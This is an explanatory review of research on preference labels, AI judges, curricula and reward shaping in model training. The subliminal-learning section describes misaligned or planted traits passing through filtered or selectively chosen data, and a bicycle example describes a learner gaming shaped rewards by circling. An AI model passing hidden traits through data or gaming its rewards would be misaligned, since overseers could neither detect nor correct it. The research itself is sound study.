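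In interviews, the three experts described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and thought that suggesting professional help was enough to set a boundary. Expert B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and go on to seek help. Expert C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot said it was an AI and not a professional. Few chatbots did, so C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. A's average mark for boundaries was 3.8 and C's was 2.1.

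Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled. The evidence for this is good on boundaries, where C could state the rule behind the low marks. It is weaker elsewhere, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were. Jafari and colleagues also contradict themselves about the harm scales, saying that 5 is the best mark on every scale but interpreting C's high marks for harm as a sign that C saw more danger. If 5 was the best mark, C saw the least danger, which would undermine their description of C as the strictest judge throughout.

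The form of the label also affects how much such a disagreement matters. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4 for boundaries, but C also gave a 2 to 92% of all answers. C was applying a standard that nearly every answer failed rather than ranking the answers in the opposite order from A. Asking the judges to compare answers would have removed a constant difference in strictness, but comparisons don't help when judges disagree about which answer is better.

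### What averaging removes

Suppose three judges with outlooks like these rate two answers to a person who feels hopeless. Both answers suggest seeing a doctor, but only answer Q begins with a statement that it comes from an AI and not a professional. The marks are invented.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P, no reminder | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer Q, with the reminder | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

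All three judges see a difference, but the averages are equal, so a reward model trained on the averages would learn that the reminder doesn't matter. P wins two to one if the judges vote, and Q wins if the developer goes by each answer's lowest mark. The outcome therefore depends on the rule for combining labels.

Training on the judges' separate choices doesn't preserve the disagreement either, because a standard reward model gives each response a single score and can't keep one for C and another for A and B. If P gets two of the three votes, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its score log 2, or about 0.69, above the other response's. The gap would be the same if one unsure person had chosen P two times out of three.

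Strong optimisation amplifies this lead, just as it amplifies agreement. At λ = 5, a model that initially gave P and Q equally often would give P 97% of the time, and recruiting 300 judges with the same split of opinion wouldn't change that.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start rating, and keeping the labels from each outlook separate. The developer of a crisis line could then choose the outlook that suits it. The choice is harder for a general chatbot, whose users may or may not be in crisis. The researchers suggest that it respond more cautiously, or involve a person, on the kinds of question that divide experts. In their data these included questions about suicide, where ratings lay 0.60 points from their average, compared with 0.46 for questions about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

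### Whose preferences go into the data

Early preference datasets seldom recorded much about the people who gave the ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Many of these conversations were about values or controversial subjects.

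The models' ranking depended on who judged them. One Llama model fell seven places when only ratings by participants from Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places among participants from Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, because random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings.

The researchers then simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. In the US sample, the whole population tended to be less satisfied with a model chosen by 100 men than with one chosen by a representative group of 100. A model chosen by 100 white participants served the population well on average but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite when it appeared alongside up to three others.

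PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released a larger successor, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

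Zhang and colleagues argue that recruiting varied judges isn't enough if the answers they choose from are all alike. Someone grieving might want religious comfort but can't express that by choosing among four secular answers. In a survey of 15,000 people, the team offered hand-picked answers that reflected different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 models they tested gave much more uniform answers in English, nearly all of which favored secular values and self-expression.

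To test how this affects training, the researchers kept PRISM's prompts and varied only the candidate answers. GPT-4o, not a person, chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a given value, such as respect for tradition. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers barely moved towards that value, beating the starting model only about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on four deliberately diverse answers to each prompt, all written by one model, won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the test measures what a model could learn from the data, not whether people would notice the change.

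An even newer dataset uses existing surveys in place of annotators. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference examples. For example, if someone had said that family mattered more to them than work, a model wrote a dilemma about the two, along with one reply that fitted this priority and one that didn't. The models also saw each person's demographic profile, so they could have added stereotypes, although the researchers checked some of the data for this by hand.

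Agarwal and colleagues trained separate copies of a Llama model on the data for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each copy moved closer to its country's profile in an independent study of managers, with an average error up to 27.7% lower than the alternatives. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers. People from India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country. However, the researchers picked the questions where the competing models' scores differed most, and they asked evaluators what was typical, not what they wanted themselves. A model trained to match a national average can still be wrong for many people in that country.

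### Training on a person's own labels

One response to disagreement is to train on each user's own labels. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 of them compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was trained on everyone's PRISM labels together, and the third also learned a short numerical profile of each participant from that person's labels. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

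On a 100-point scale, participants rated the model trained on pooled labels 4.3 points above the ordinary model and the personalised model 5.8 points above it, so their own labels added only about 1.5 points. The model with the written description did worse than the ordinary model, mostly because its replies were shorter.

The gain may be small because PRISM recorded so little about each person. The median participant made only 19 comparisons, according to Zhang and colleagues. A model trained on pooled labels also learns what most people like, whatever their values. People who disagree about abortion may still reward the same style, including some sycophancy. Both fine-tuned models wrote first replies about 16% longer than the ordinary model's, and the pooled model lost much of its advantage once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

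### How the question is put

A reward model also depends on an assumption about what people mean by "better". Robotics researchers usually assume that people compare clips by adding up the rewards within each one. People might instead judge each decision by how far the action falls short of the best one available.

Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. In clip A it makes three moves directly away from the destination and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In clip B it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. Clip A has the higher total, but it is five points worse in the long run because it leaves the vehicle six moves further away than clip B does. With β = 1, someone who compares totals picks clip A 73% of the time, while someone who judges the vehicle's decisions picks it less than 1% of the time.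 An algorithm that assumes people use one of these rules when they actually use the other will learn the wrong reward.

When people's choices don't match an algorithm's assumption about how they choose, researchers usually change the assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change the choices. They taught participants how a delivery game awards points, so that everyone had the same goal, then varied how they collected the comparisons.

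| What the researchers changed | Aimed at totals | Aimed at decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each clip | Closer match | Closer match |
| Taught people to calculate it | Closer match | Closer match |
| Taught them, then switched to another game | Closer match | No clear change |
| Changed only the question | Closer match, small effect | No clear change |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant change was towards judging decisions.

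The first experiment had about 40 people in each condition, but the others had only 9 or 10. The statistical tests for these smaller experiments compared individual choices, and each person made about 50, so the tests probably overstate how certain the effects are.

### Better measurement or a steered answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their goal without changing the goal itself. Their design supports this, because the participants had all learned the same point values. It also let the researchers test whether an intervention improved measurement, by training a reward model on the participants' choices and checking whether the resulting policy scored well in the game.

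It usually scored better, but a closer match to the assumption didn't guarantee this. People who were taught to compare totals matched the assumption much more closely, yet the rewards learned from their choices worked worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what totals can reveal about the goal. In a second game, teaching people to judge decisions didn't improve the match, but the learned rewards worked better. Developers who check only whether labels fit their model could therefore choose the wrong interface.

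Chatbots seldom have a known goal to check against. Asking labellers "Which answer shows better medical judgement?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?" may produce more useful labels for the ibuprofen problem, but it also tells them to give less weight to warmth or brevity, which is a decision about what the chatbot should value. Showing a score beside each answer would steer labellers even more. The score was correct by definition in the delivery game, but for a chatbot it would be someone's opinion, and labellers might simply repeat it.

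Labellers may also deliberately steer what a model learns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a study by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. Their labels may therefore reflect what they want the system to learn rather than what they would choose for themselves.

### Ratings against rankings

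The response format can change the result even when no one tries to steer it. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings of single answers and choices between pairs. They converted the ratings into preferences and found that these conflicted with the direct choices about 60% of the time, for both human and AI judges. Some conflicts are mild, as when two answers both get a 5 but one wins the direct comparison.

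Other conflicts suggest that people attend to different things depending on whether they rate one answer or compare two. Judges tended to give higher ratings to answers that contained a lot of information, but favoured accuracy when they saw two answers side by side. For example, a long, confident reply about ibuprofen that doesn't mention the kidneys might get a 6 on its own, but the omission is easier to see next to a shorter reply that does mention them.

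The format also affected how evaluators judged the finished models. Models that used ranking data beat those that used rating data when evaluators made comparisons, but not when they gave ratings. An evaluation can therefore favour methods whose training labels were collected in the same format.

Kirk and colleagues found less conflict between ratings and rankings in PRISM-X, where participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting. Their ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time. The 100-point scale left less room for ties than Bansal and colleagues' seven-point scale, and participants had already spent several minutes with each model. Participants' behaviour was a much poorer guide to their preferences. The model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing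 among the four.

### Models in place of human judges

Developers can avoid some of the cost and inconsistency of human judges by asking a language model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of written principles and used them in two stages:

1. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer in light of a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.
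2. The fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the one that better followed a principle. These AI-generated preference labels then replaced human labels for harmlessness in RLHF, while the labels for helpfulness still came from people.

Crowdworkers judged the result less harmful than a model trained with human labels for harmlessness. People still supplied the values, but as a few written principles instead of many thousands of labels. This makes the values easier to inspect and allows disputes to be settled with a single sentence. For example, a principle that the chatbot must always say it is an AI would decide the psychiatrists' disagreement in favour of Expert C.

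The best-known direct comparison of human and AI feedback is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those from a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, and they preferred summaries from a policy trained on human labels to the baseline's 73% of the time. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each about half the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

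PRISM-X is a more recent study and a more demanding test, because the model has to stand in for a particular person. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the four models as that person would. In one version GPT-4o read the person's conversations, and in another it held conversations of its own. The table compares the rankings from both versions with the person's own ratings from the same session.

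| Source of the ranking | Picked the person's favourite | Agreement with the full ranking (1 = identical, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |

When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the simulated results correlated with the human ones at 0.98 and 0.99, but a high correlation is fairly easy to reach with only four models to rank. The version that read the human conversations also reversed the top two models, so its result was wrong on the study's main question of whether personal labels beat pooled ones.

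Paying the 530 participants in the human experiment £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes cost only about £5,500. A developer who needs to know which of two very different models people prefer could reasonably start with simulated users, but the savings would not justify relying on them when the difference is small or individual tastes matter.

AI judges also share many human biases. GPT-4o favoured longer answers and sycophantic ones about as strongly as people did, so replacing people with GPT-4o would not remove these biases from the labels. It was much more influenced than people were by a model's position on the screen. If the order is random, this bias mostly adds noise, but if one model always appears in the favoured position, that model will look better than it is. The simulated users were also far more alike than real ones, which makes them especially unsuitable for finding out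 where people disagree. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate individuals better.

### Traits hidden in a model's data

Data from a model can also carry traits that no reader would notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a small GPT-4.1 model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on them. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

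Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of unrelated questions.

The effect generally required the teacher and student to share a starting model. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. Suppose the teacher is the starting model after one small training step. If a student with the same starting parameters takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject, its parameters cannot move away from the teacher's. Training on the numbers affects the student's answer about owls because the numbers reflect small parameter changes that also affect that answer. The numbers have no such connection to owls in a student with different parameters.

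Follow-up work suggests that the effect is real but easily disrupted. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced much of it to a small number of words or digits where a teacher with a different trait would have produced a different one. When they left these out of the training signal, the trait mostly failed to transfer. Paraphrasing the prompts also often prevented the transfer.

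The condition of a shared starting model is easy to meet, because developers often train a model on the output of a closely related one. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, answers close to the learner's own style tended to work best, which is a reason to choose a related teacher. A developer who does so should check the teacher's general behaviour as well as the content of its answers.

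A judge has less room to pass on a trait through preference labels than through free text, because each label only picks one of two existing answers. But *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) found that selection alone can transmit a trait. The researchers chose subsets of an ordinary preference dataset so that models trained on them acquired a trait that no single example revealed. The effect also appeared in models with other architectures, so using a different starting model doesn't protect against such hidden effects.

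## Experiments on curricula and added rewards

A teacher can influence what a model learns without showing or judging any answers. The teacher can choose which tasks the model practises and in what order, or add small rewards for progress towards a goal, such as a point for each move in the right direction. In the experiments below, people designed the task schedules and added rewards, but programs or other models usually measured how hard a task was, and programs checked most of the answers.

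### The case for easy examples first

In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Some networks saw the full range of shapes throughout. Others began with easier shapes that vary less (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and switched to the full range later. Training lasted up to 256 passes through 10,000 images, and the networks did best when they spent the first 128 passes on the easier shapes.

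These networks had also seen more distinct images by the end. To test whether this explained the result, the team trained a network on both sets mixed together. It did about as well as networks that switched after only 16 passes and significantly worse than the best curriculum, so the order of the sets mattered in this experiment.

A second experiment trained a language model on five-word snippets of Wikipedia. The first pass used only snippets whose words were all among the 5,000 most common, and each later pass added 5,000 words until the vocabulary reached 20,000. The comparison model used all 20,000 from the start. The curriculum lowered the average error, measured as the logarithm of the rank the model gave the correct word, from 2.83 to 2.78, a small but statistically significant difference.

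Bengio and colleagues suggest that a learner wastes less time if it avoids examples it isn't ready for, and that easy examples may steer training towards better solutions. Some hard examples are also misleading. The team trained a simple classifier on two overlapping groups of points. Leaving out the points on the wrong side of the ideal boundary reduced its error rate from 17.1% to 16.3%, an improvement that came from selecting examples rather than ordering them.

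### A test of thousands of orderings

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when the order of training examples matters. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably models trained without it classified it correctly. They compared standard training, which uses all the images from the start, with three schedules that gradually enlarge the training set by adding images from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order. The random schedule shows whether any benefit comes from the order or just from starting with a small set.

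The researchers tried 180 schedules for each order. The best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average run by luck alone, so they ran standard training 540 times for comparison. They divided these runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as a baseline. None of the schedules was significantly better than this baseline in ordinary training.

| Training condition | Result |
|---|---|
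| 100 passes, original labels | No order significantly better than standard training |
| About 5 passes | Easy-to-hard better than standard training; hard-to-easy not |
| About 1 pass | Easy-to-hard better by more; random order with a growing set also better |
| 20% to 80% of labels scrambled | Easy-to-hard better than all the alternatives by a large margin |

The order in which images are shown may matter little in long training because networks tend to learn them in a consistent order anyway. Only the hard-to-easy schedule clearly changed the order of learning.

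The result for scrambled labels again partly reflects the selection of images, because at 20% and 60% noise the best schedules in effect never used the mislabelled ones. The gains in short training also don't account for first having to train the models that score the images.

Wu and colleagues warn against applying their results to very different tasks, but a small test on a language model produced a similar result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned a model in five planned steps, then repeated the training with the steps shuffled. The curriculum's best score was clearly higher at only one step, 0.322 against 0.258. Scores fluctuated more with the shuffled order, but the researchers tried only one shuffle, so another might have been steadier.

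### When a question teaches nothing

Difficulty has a more direct effect in reward training that compares several answers to the same question. As noted earlier, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight answers that are all right or all wrong. If each answer independently has probability p of being right, then:

chance of a useful group = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate | Chance of a useful group | Average number of answers per useful group |
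|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | About 1,000 |

The formula is symmetric, so a question the model gets right 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it gets right 1% of the time. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that the squared credits in a group add up to the same total whether one answer is right or half of them are. By this measure, difficulty affects how often a group is useful for training, but not how much the model learns from a useful group.

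Developers can sample more answers per question. At a 1% success rate, going from eight answers to 64 raises the chance of a useful group from 8% to 47%. But this takes more compute, and the same 64 answers could have covered eight questions with eight answers each.

Useless groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that they made up 44% of the groups of eight in its training data. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), most groups become almost entirely correct as a model improves, and the few remaining mistakes receive large negative credits. When seven of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

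A small group of answers can also give a poor estimate of how rare a right answer is. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a credit of 2.65, but if the model's true success rate on that question is 1%, the credit based on that rate would be 9.9. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that small groups therefore undervalue rare successes on hard questions. The researchers tested this on 50 questions from each of two datasets, all with one right answer in eight, by sampling 128 answers to each question. The true rate appeared to be below one in eight on 24 questions from one dataset and 15 from the other. On the remaining 26 and 35, it appeared to be one in eight or higher, so these counts show errors in both directions, not a consistent bias.

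### Choosing questions by difficulty

Developers can remove unproductive questions before training, but which questions are unproductive depends on the model. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), each model answered every maths question 16 times, and the developers dropped the questions it always or never got right. They kept 46% of the questions for a model with 7 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion, mainly because the larger model got more questions right all 16 times.

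A question can still be useful after a model fails it 16 times. A model with a 5% success rate on a question fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time, yet a group of eight answers to that question would be useful about a third of the time. Developers can instead aim for a range of success rates. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83% of groups are useful if the rate is between 20% and 80%.

The formula counts groups that change the model, whether or not they teach it anything worthwhile. A model that guesses at random on "Is this combination safe, yes or no?" succeeds 50% of the time, so a filter would treat the question as ideal. Training would then reward some guesses along with reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer.

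Experiments support training near the limit of a model's ability. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind Community Alignment) found reward training most effective on problems that are neither already solved nor impossible. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2009 that learners focus on such examples.

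Difficulty may matter for worked examples too. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a learner on a stronger model's answers to about 15,600 maths questions. They compared this with fine-tuning on about 10,000 of those questions, leaving out the ones the learner had never solved during its own reward training. The smaller set gave similar results in maths and better results in general reasoning, so additional training can't explain the improvement. However, the general reasoning scores include the benchmarks on which many answers seem to have failed because of their format.

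Another option is to make hard questions easier. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) describes methods that give hints when a model fails, or break a problem into stages. Suppose a problem has two independent parts and a model gets each right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 1% of the time. A group of answers to the whole problem is useful 8% of the time, while a group of answers to either part is useful 57% of the time. However, someone has to decide how to divide the problem, and that division may favour one method of solving it.

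### Starting with mathematics

A curriculum can also order whole subjects. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained models first on maths, then on a mixture of maths, science, coding, logic, tables and program simulation. They expected maths to bring out general habits, such as checking and backtracking, that the models could then apply in other subjects. Programs checked most of the answers, and a language model compared the science answers with known solutions.

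| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on mixed subjects | 55.1 | 41.9 |
| Worked maths examples, then rewards on mixed subjects | 57.7 | 47.0 |
| Worked maths examples, rewards on maths, then rewards on mixed subjects | 61.3 | 51.5 |

These are average scores on 16 benchmarks. Adding the maths-reward stage raised the Qwen model's score on all 16 and the Llama model's on 15, so the improvement doesn't depend on a few unusual tasks.

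It is less clear that the order of the stages caused the gain. The comparison removes the maths stage instead of moving it, so the full curriculum may have involved more reward training in total. A better control would spread the same maths questions through the mixed stage and keep the number of updates equal. Without that control, the gain could come from more training, more maths or the order.

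The intermediate scores also suggest that training on maths helps with only some other skills. Rewards on maths raised scores in science and tables but lowered them in coding and program simulation, which recovered in the mixed stage. Logic scores stayed near zero until the models trained on logic.

The training recipe used for Qwen produced negligible gains on Llama, so Pang and colleagues started from a version of Llama that already followed instructions and split the maths stage into medium questions followed by hard ones. They report that this order made training more stable. Because they also changed the starting model, the final scores don't isolate the effect of the order.

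### Fixed and adaptive curricula

The same question can be too hard at the start of training and too easy by the end. In this invented example, a model practises three kinds of medical question:

| Questions about | Success rate at first | Useful groups at first | Success rate later | Useful groups later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single drugs | 50% | 99% | 99% | 8% |
| Pairs of drugs | 10% | 57% | 50% | 99% |
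| Patients with several illnesses | 0.1% | 0.8% | 10% | 57% |

A designer who fixes the schedule in advance has to guess when the model will be ready to move from single drugs to pairs. If the model learns faster than expected, it spends the rest of that stage on questions that seldom teach it anything, and if it learns more slowly, it moves on too soon. An adaptive curriculum chooses questions according to the model's current performance. Bengio and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested only fixed schedules, so Wu and colleagues' negative result for ordinary training doesn't rule out a benefit from adaptive ones.

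Adaptive methods need an up-to-date measure of difficulty. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples more groups than it needs and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. The selection adjusts automatically as the model learns, but the model still has to write the discarded answers. *ThinkPrior* tries to avoid this extra work by estimating difficulty before the model has written any answers.

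*VI-CuRL* (2026) compares several other approaches. SENT ranks questions by the starting model's uncertainty, a ranking that may become outdated as the model learns. AdaRFT and VCRL use rewards to adjust the difficulty during training, so they need a way to check answers. *VI-CuRL* instead uses the model's confidence, which is available even when nobody knows the right answer. Confidence is an imperfect substitute for checking answers because a model can be wrongly sure, for example, that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril.

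### Rewards along the way

If success is very rare, a teacher can also reward progress. Researchers call this reward shaping, after a method of animal training. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure. A simulated learner had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. It earned rewards for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected rewards on every lap.

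Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a small loop. In a four-step version, A is furthest from the goal, C is nearest, and B and D lie between them on opposite sides. Every step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal from C earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal.

A lap from A through B, C and D earns two bonuses, which add 6, and takes four steps, which subtract 4. Each lap therefore adds 2 to the learner's total, so it can always increase that total by riding another lap before it finishes.

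The remedy is to charge for moving away as much as the learner earns for moving closer. Suppose the designer gives each point a number, called its potential, and sets the bonus for a step to the change in potential:

| Step | Bonus for approaching only | Potential before and after | Bonus from the change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | 0, then 3 | +3 |
| B to C | +3 | 3, then 6 | +3 |
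| C to D | 0 | 6, then 3 | −3 |
| D to A | 0 | 3, then 0 | −3 |
| Whole lap | +6 | | 0 |

The bonuses now cancel over the lap, so the learner gains nothing from another lap and loses 4 points. It still gets a bonus for every step towards the goal.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this result. A bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form:

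bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

A state is the situation the learner is in, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. When γ = 1, delay makes no difference, and the formula gives the bonuses in the loop.

The proof is easiest to see when γ = 1. Add up the bonuses over a complete run, and every potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only two terms remain:

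total bonus = Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In this case the theorem assumes that every run eventually reaches the same end state, to which the designer can give a potential of 0. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(first state) whichever route the learner takes, so they can't make one route better than another. In the example, the final step from C to the goal has a bonus of 0 − 6 = −6, but the 100 points for arriving outweigh it. When γ is below 1, later bonuses count for less, but the discounted total still depends only on the starting state.

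Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus not of this form, apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward, can make the wrong policy best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use other bonuses safely. Skalse and colleagues later worked out every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

### What the theorem doesn't promise

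The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly a learner finds it. The most helpful potential is the total reward that the best policy could still earn from each state, because it lets the learner recognise a good action from its immediate consequences. A designer who knew these totals would already have solved most of the problem, so in practice designers have to estimate them. For a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of moves remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

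A good estimate doesn't guarantee faster learning either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that bonuses of this kind only marginally sped up the training of a humanoid robot. The clearer benefit was that the results depended less on the size of the bonuses than they did with ordinary shaping, which should make the bonuses easier to tune.

A misleading potential can slow a learner down. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, the bonuses have the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates of each action's value. The potential therefore works like a first guess that experience can correct. If the potential is high in a dead end, the learner may need many visits to correct it, and training may stop before then.

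Learners with other limitations can also go wrong. In the loop, a learner at A that looks only two steps ahead counts the +6 in bonuses on the way to C but not the −6 that comes later. This helps if C leads to the goal and does harm otherwise. A time limit has a similar effect. If a run can stop at C while its potential is still 6, the learner keeps bonuses that the later −6 would have cancelled.

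A potential-based bonus with γ = 1 adds the same total to every answer to a question, because the answers share a starting state. If a group-based method such as GRPO compares only total rewards, it subtracts the bonus along with the group's average, so the model still learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers. Partial credit that ranks some wrong answers above others, such as a mark for each correct step, gives the model something to learn from, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

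## Experiments on teaching that narrows exploration

Worked examples, bonuses for progress and a planned order of tasks all pass on the designer's idea of how to solve a problem. A good idea can save the learner a lot of searching, but the learner may stop looking for a better solution once it has one.

Suppose a language model uses method A on 95% of its attempts at a maths problem and a better method, B, on the other 5%. If reward training samples answers in groups of 16, B appears in 56% of the groups, so training has many chances to reinforce it. If fine-tuning on demonstrations of A first reduces B's share to 0.1%, B appears in only 1.6% of groups. But without any demonstrations, a model may rarely succeed at the task by any method, and a few demonstrations could spare it thousands of failed attempts.

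### The argument for letting machines discover

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that building in human knowledge helps at first but eventually holds progress back. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning can use the extra computing while hand-built knowledge cannot. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

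Sutton's cases compare whole research programmes over decades, during which much else changed. They also mostly concern knowledge that programmers wrote into systems by hand, whereas demonstrations are data, and learning from huge amounts of data is one of the general methods he recommends. Even the vision systems he praises keep a little structure chosen by their designers, such as convolution, which assumes that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

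Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at most of them. They also object to human ratings, because a rater judges an action before seeing its consequences, and a learner can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer rewards based on the measured results of an action. For a health assistant, that could mean a user's resting heart rate instead of an expert's opinion of the advice.

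Silver and Sutton's essay reports no new experiments. Its leading example is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs created by people. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking them. Silver and Sutton also leave people a role in choosing the goal and saying whether they are satisfied with the result.

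### Preschoolers and a squeaking toy

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested whether teaching narrows children's exploration. They built a toy from coloured pipes and gave it four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face reversed.

The researchers gave the toy to 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. An adult introduced it in one of four ways:

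- **Taught (25 children):** she said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak twice.
- **Interrupted (20):** she gave the same demonstration, then said she had to stop and deal with something else.
- **Accidental (20):** she claimed to have just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, then did it again.
- **No demonstration (20):** she only showed the toy and looked at it for a moment.

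She then invited every child to work out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

| Group | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | Not compared | 1.15 |

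The taught children explored less and found fewer of the other functions. They also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain the difference. The statistical tests compared the taught group with the other three combined. A significant result can't establish that those three groups were alike, though Bonawitz and colleagues interpret it as evidence that they were. The accidental group's playing time was much closer to the taught group's than to that of the group that saw no demonstration.

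### Why a child may stop looking

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the taught children were reasonable. A helpful adult who knows the toy and offers to explain it would show everything it does, so if she shows only the squeaker, there is probably nothing else to find. The theory of showing and doing describes this inference from what a teacher leaves out.

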